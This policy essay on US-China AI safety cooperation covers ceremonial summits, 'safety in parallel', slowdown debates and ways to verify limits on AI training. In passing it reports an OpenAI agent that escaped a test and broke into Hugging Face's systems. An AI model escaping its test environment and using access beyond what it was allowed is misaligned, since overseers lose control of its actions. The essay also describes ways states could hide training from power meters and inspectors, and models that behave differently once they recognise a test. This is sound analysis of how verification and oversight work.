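Both governments also have other partners. In July 2026, a year after proposing it, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times (2026) reports partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, so the figure of 29 may include China. China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", a criticism aimed at American chip controls.

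Six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, nor did Google or Meta.

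### Ceremony or useful contact?

Jeffrey Prescott of the Carnegie Endowment has criticised the 2026 talks as largely ceremonial, and much of the record supports him. Three summits in one year produced a dialogue with no published agenda, a channel with no published conditions for using it, and a military promise that neither government put in writing. The two countries also continued to compete over AI. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and right after the meeting Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

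Beijing has done little to give the talks more substance. According to an essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, China has set no clear public objectives for the dialogue and has left much of the agenda to the Americans. The essay still calls regular contact vital, citing the OpenAI agent that escaped from a test in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

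Defenders of the talks mostly accept that the results so far are thin. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published during the September visit, said that expectations should be low because earlier engagement had produced little but frustration, but that the two governments should build channels before they need them. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contact and crisis mechanisms could give the relationship more durable stability than the leaders' personal friendship can. This seems right about crises, because officials who have never spoken would be badly placed to explain a runaway AI model to each other in an emergency.

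Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, makes a more hard-headed case for the talks. She told an audience in San Francisco that talking lets the United States see where China is going with AI, including its failures and vulnerabilities, and how to exploit them. By this reasoning, talks are worthwhile even if China never keeps a promise. But Chinese officials can read her remarks too, and if they think the Americans are there to look for weaknesses, they have good reason to keep sending diplomats rather than engineers.

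## Which kinds of safety cooperation can work between states with different aims?

If engineers join the US-China talks, the two governments will have to decide what the engineers may discuss. Some proposals would have them swap advice on testing models, and others would eventually put each country's inspectors in the other's data centres. The proposals differ mainly in how far each government would have to rely on the other's good behaviour.

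### Safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) makes one of the most modest proposals, "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan thinks the two governments don't trust each other and probably can't reach binding agreements "with real teeth" at present. He therefore proposes that each make its own models safer, whatever the other does, because its own security depends on it.

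Under this plan, officials and scientists would use talks to share some warnings and testing methods, such as how to check whether a model can design new pathogens or evade its operator's control. Each government would also learn what precautions the other takes. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions tend to assume there are none. American researchers have more experience of testing for extreme risks, while Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system that registers and tests models. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from that system without copying its restrictions on speech.

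Sheehan thinks American officials could tell through dialogue whether their Chinese counterparts had thought hard about a risk, without having to take their word that Beijing takes it "very seriously". A delegation has probably worked on the problem if it can explain how it tests models that behave differently once they recognise a test. Sheehan accepts that this is better evidence of competence than of intentions. Soviet scientists, for example, used their expertise in anthrax to make weapons.

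His Carnegie colleague Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, is more specific about what to hold back. Singer argues that the two sides could discuss how to organise red teams, groups that attack a model to find its weaknesses. They should not reveal the prompts they use to make a model disclose sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. Singer thinks this conversation has become possible partly because Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's.

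### Leaks, and chips for safety

Sceptics worry that such exchanges will leak capability to a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, divide this worry into four risks:

- Joint safety research may make everyone's models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models both better behaved and more useful.
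- It may help the weaker side catch up.
- It may expose other secrets. To estimate what an AI system could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers need to know how that infrastructure works.
- It may let one side plant a backdoor in a shared tool.

They then assessed four areas of research against these risks. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and on written protocols, such as safety frameworks and definitions of an AI incident, than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. Cooperating on evaluations is hard because a serious test for biological or nuclear misuse draws on knowledge that governments keep secret.

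Sheehan and Singer, by contrast, would start with evaluations. Singer also co-wrote the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, and the disagreement is mostly about how detailed the exchanges should be. Sheehan would fall back on "broader approaches to testing" if technical exchanges proved too risky, and a written procedure for running a test counts as a protocol. General advice is less risky but also less useful, since Shanghai AI Lab, for example, already knows that red teams are a good idea. Talks at that level would mostly help each side understand the other's precautions.

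Fears of leaks are also somewhat late, because American and Chinese researchers already write AI safety papers together. Since 2017, Americans have co-written such papers with Chinese researchers more often than with those of any other foreign country, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

The other main worry is that Beijing will offer safety measures in exchange for advanced chips. Singer would reject any "chips for safety" deal, and Sheehan would walk away if such a deal were all Chinese officials wanted. Sheehan's reason is that making AI safe takes years of sustained work, and he doubts that a government would do it properly as a concession.

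He is probably right about AI, but the principle isn't universal. Foreign money helped China phase out CFCs, for example, and air monitors could show whether it had. Paying for compliance can work when the buyer can measure the result from outside. Nobody can yet measure the safety of a Chinese model that way, so an American government that traded chips for safety couldn't check whether China had kept its side of the deal, and couldn't easily take the chips back.

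### Agreeing to slow down

Some people think parallel efforts will fail because the race itself is the problem. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in the United States, that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. Bessent gave a short version on 8 September 2026 when he said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

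The argument depends on the claim about China. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, urged the Trump administration to test that claim by asking Beijing. It suggested that the two governments agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat" from AI, one serious enough to justify slowing development. The phrase came from a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, that many observers took as Beijing's conditions for the September talks. CCTV wanted the two sides to separate such threats from ordinary technological competition, and it wanted proof that any rules would bind American companies as firmly as Chinese ones.

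The Center for American Progress considers that second condition mostly met, because American officials have restricted American models and state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI. This is generous, because CCTV also asked the United States to publish its rules for deciding which models are dangerous, and two months later the administration was still refusing to release them.

The think tank also argues that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to talk. A rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Party's rule, and the Party probably believes it can control its own laboratories but not an American one that rushes out a new model. This is plausible, but it would give Beijing a reason to want American companies to slow down, not necessarily to slow down its own.

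### How China has reacted

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an AI slowdown in an essay on 12 September 2026. He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wrote that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed.

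Within days a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the essay "fearmongering". The state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the same newspaper, quotes Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate really wanted to contain China.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found a more mixed picture. Chinese officials did not respond when Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 AI employees said in June and July that safety might require a slower pace. When Amodei combined the idea with an attack on the Party and a request for tighter chip controls, officials responded, mainly to the attack. Outside the government, many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan wouldn't work. Some influential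 members of China's AI policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in a slower pace as one response. Because those people are unnamed, their influence is hard to judge.

More recent evidence is mixed. In mid-November an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, but that the *Qiushi* article didn't call for slowing down. On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier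 Research* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him as opposing restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another".

Gao objected to the slowdown itself, so hostility to Amodei's essay can't be the whole explanation. China's position in the race probably matters too. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. A government that is catching up this fast has little reason to stop, although it would lose less from a freeze now than it would have a year ago.

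American leaders sound much the same. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Neither government is known to have offered the other a slowdown, so Thompson's premise that China won't slow down is untested.

### The case for and against binding limits

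Supporters of a binding agreement think a promise to slow down does little good if either side can break it undetected. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents one of the most detailed plans for such an agreement. In its scenario, Plan A, Washington and Beijing promise in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence. They halt frontier development in 2035, when models match the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. Safety research continues during the pause. Because both sides stop, neither loses ground to the other. Both also face a lower risk of catastrophe and save money, some of which they could spend on verification.

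A serious weakness, according to the same paper, is that each country would still gain by advancing in secret, and the temptation would grow as computers improved. Suppose that when the pause begins, a cheating country needs a year to train a forbidden model on a hidden cluster, and that the cluster's computing power doubles every year. After five years the same work would take about 11 days. Inspectors who need a month to notice and report a breach would then be too slow, though they would have been fast enough at the start.

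Other objections are more political. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Lewis, who has negotiated with China for the United States, said in October that arms control was not a suitable model for AI at this stage because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He would start with standards and guidelines. Negotiators would also have to choose what to limit. Computing power is easy to count, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it, so a fixed limit would gradually become less effective.

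These objections are stronger against a treaty in 2027 than against one in 2035. Sheehan himself says that parallel efforts may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. They could do that only if someone had already worked out how to verify a limit on training.

### How could anyone check a limit on training?

The largest AI models need thousands of specialised chips running for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gives inspectors something to check. They would have to confirm that each country used its declared chips as it claimed and had no large stock of undeclared ones.

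The basic method for declared chips is to account for how their computing time was used. Suppose an agreement bans any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, and that each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A banned run would then take about 28 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its operator could prove that 50 million of them went on answering customers' questions, only 22 million would be left, too few for a banned run.

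But two such data centres, or one over two months, would have 44 million unexplained hours, so inspectors would have to add up these hours across sites and over time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect cheats to spread training over many small sites for this reason, and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small ones. They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with a very slow link to the outside could still serve customers, who need only text, but could not efficiently exchange the much larger volumes of data that joint training requires.

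The proof that the 50 million hours were honest is the difficult part. Researchers have proposed several methods:

| Method | How it would work | What is still unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Inspectors count chips and install cameras so that none can leave unnoticed | Little technically, but governments must let inspectors in |
| Chips that report their location | A chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay shows roughly where it is | Whether a state could extract the chip's secret key and fake the answer |
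| Traffic records | A device makes a coded record of all data entering and leaving a data centre, to compare with the operator's claims later | *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only an outline design |
| Repeating the work | Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work at a site that both sides trust | How to build such a site |
| Power meters | A meter outside the operator's control looks for the electrical pattern of training | How well it works on a real AI data centre |
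| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report breaches, or inspectors question them | Whether staff would talk, especially in a one-party state |

The power meter is the most interesting of these because inspectors could fit it to an existing building without having to trust the operator's chips or software. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Chips that answer customers' questions don't share a rhythm.

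Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software to find this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations it caught at least 96 percent of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. They then tried eight ways of hiding the training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle worked. It hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale experiments, this method needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

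Kimpson and colleagues tested this on simulated power data because they had no measurements from a real facility with many chips. Other computing tasks whose power use has a similar rhythm also set off the alarm. Earlier methods have failed when people tried to fool them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites classifiers that identified training with 95 percent accuracy on existing datasets. But Kimpson and colleagues describe a similar method whose accuracy fell from 98 percent to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases when researchers disguised the work.

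A power meter is also much worse at measuring how much computing took place than at identifying what kind. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same team found that a power reading alone couldn't rule out hidden work larger than the machine's declared capacity, because hidden work can use simpler and faster arithmetic. If inspectors could also repeat the declared work and restrict how the operator ran the machine, the possible hidden work fell to about 6 percent of capacity in the strictest case.

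None of these methods would find an undeclared data centre. Infrared cameras might detect the heat, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could hide such sites on the seabed. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory, since few companies make them. This tracking becomes harder as China makes more of its own chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a subtler way to cheat, where a country does forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then uses the results in a permitted training run at a monitored site. Inspectors would have to read the permitted run's code to catch this.

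Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify an agreement, but that many of the tools don't exist yet or have never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the tools need years of development, though they think inspectors with access to data centres could do much of the verification sooner. Their report assumes that both governments badly want an agreement, which neither does now.

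### Six proposals

The table compares six proposed forms of cooperation on four questions. The Communist Party's interests are included because Chinese enforcement depends mostly on them.

| Proposal | Does it need honest enforcement by the other side? | Can outsiders see a breach? | Does the Party want it for its own reasons? | What might it give away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Partly, since a government can report only what it knows about its companies' models | Sometimes, if the victim traces the intrusion | Yes, to avoid a conflict by mistake | Weak points in the caller's models and defences |
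| Shared methods for testing dangerous capabilities | No | There is no promise to break | Yes, for runaway AI and biological misuse | Hints on how to build the capability |
| Protection of model weights | Not for shared security standards, but a promise not to steal would | Rarely | Partly: it fears theft but promotes open-weight models | Details of security systems |
| Common content labels | Yes | Often, because unlabelled content circulates in public | Yes, partly because labels help it police speech | Little technology, but perhaps users' identities |
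| Agreed red lines | Yes | For open-weight models, but rarely for others | Yes for runaway AI, doubtful for hacking tools | What each side's tests can detect |
| Limits on training | Yes, and inspectors would have to confirm it | Not reliably yet | Not at present | Chips, code and research plans |

Sharing testing methods works best because a government that ignores good advice mainly hurts itself and leaves its rival no worse off. American officials could safely discuss nuclear locks with Moscow for the same reason. The Center for American Progress would extend this approach to all research on aligning and controlling AI. It thinks Americans should consider publishing theirs even if China doesn't reciprocate, because Chinese developers might build it into widely downloaded open-weight models. But some alignment research also makes models more capable, so sharing all of it goes too far.

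A hotline could start with the "selective sharing" suggested by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in which the two sides first discuss limited information about incidents, including ones already in the news. An American briefing on how an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face would be a good first step, and China would learn from it even if it never made a call itself.

Content labels are the easiest item to agree on and the least relevant to catastrophe. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended cooperating through industry groups on tracing AI-generated content, and that seems the right level. Governments should be careful about what a common label records, because one that identified the person who made a video would help Chinese police find a dissident.

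Cooperation on protecting model weights has limited value. Better security would keep powerful models away from criminals, but Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Each government's spies also have good reason to want the other country's weights, so a promise not to steal them would be hard to believe.

If the United States and China agreed on red lines, American researchers could download a newly released open-weight Chinese model and test whether it helps with pathogens. Chinese researchers couldn't do the same with the most advanced American models, whose weights are secret. The United States would therefore be harder to inspect, despite its more open political system. It also has no federal law requiring companies to test for such risks, so Beijing would have its own reasons to doubt American enforcement.

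MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, suggests a way for each country to rely less on the other. A neutral body would set safety standards for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and independent auditors would test models against them. The United States could then require cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to host only foreign open models that had passed, and China could do the same to American models. The scheme wouldn't stop determined users from downloading a failed model elsewhere, or cover models that a company or an army keeps to itself. But it would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to pass the tests, even if Chinese officials didn't enforce them.

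Limits on training would do the most to slow a dangerous race, but they are the least ready. The two governments can study how to check a limit before they agree on one, and Bucknall and colleagues rate verification research among the safer things for rivals to do together. Joint measurement of nuclear tests is a good precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that capped the size of underground nuclear tests, but it didn't take effect until 1990, partly because the Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists set up instruments at its test site and measure a real explosion. An AI equivalent could be as small as putting a power meter on one ordinary data centre in each country and having the operators try to hide some training runs. It would reveal very little about either side's best models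 and would supply the real measurements that Kimpson and colleagues lacked.
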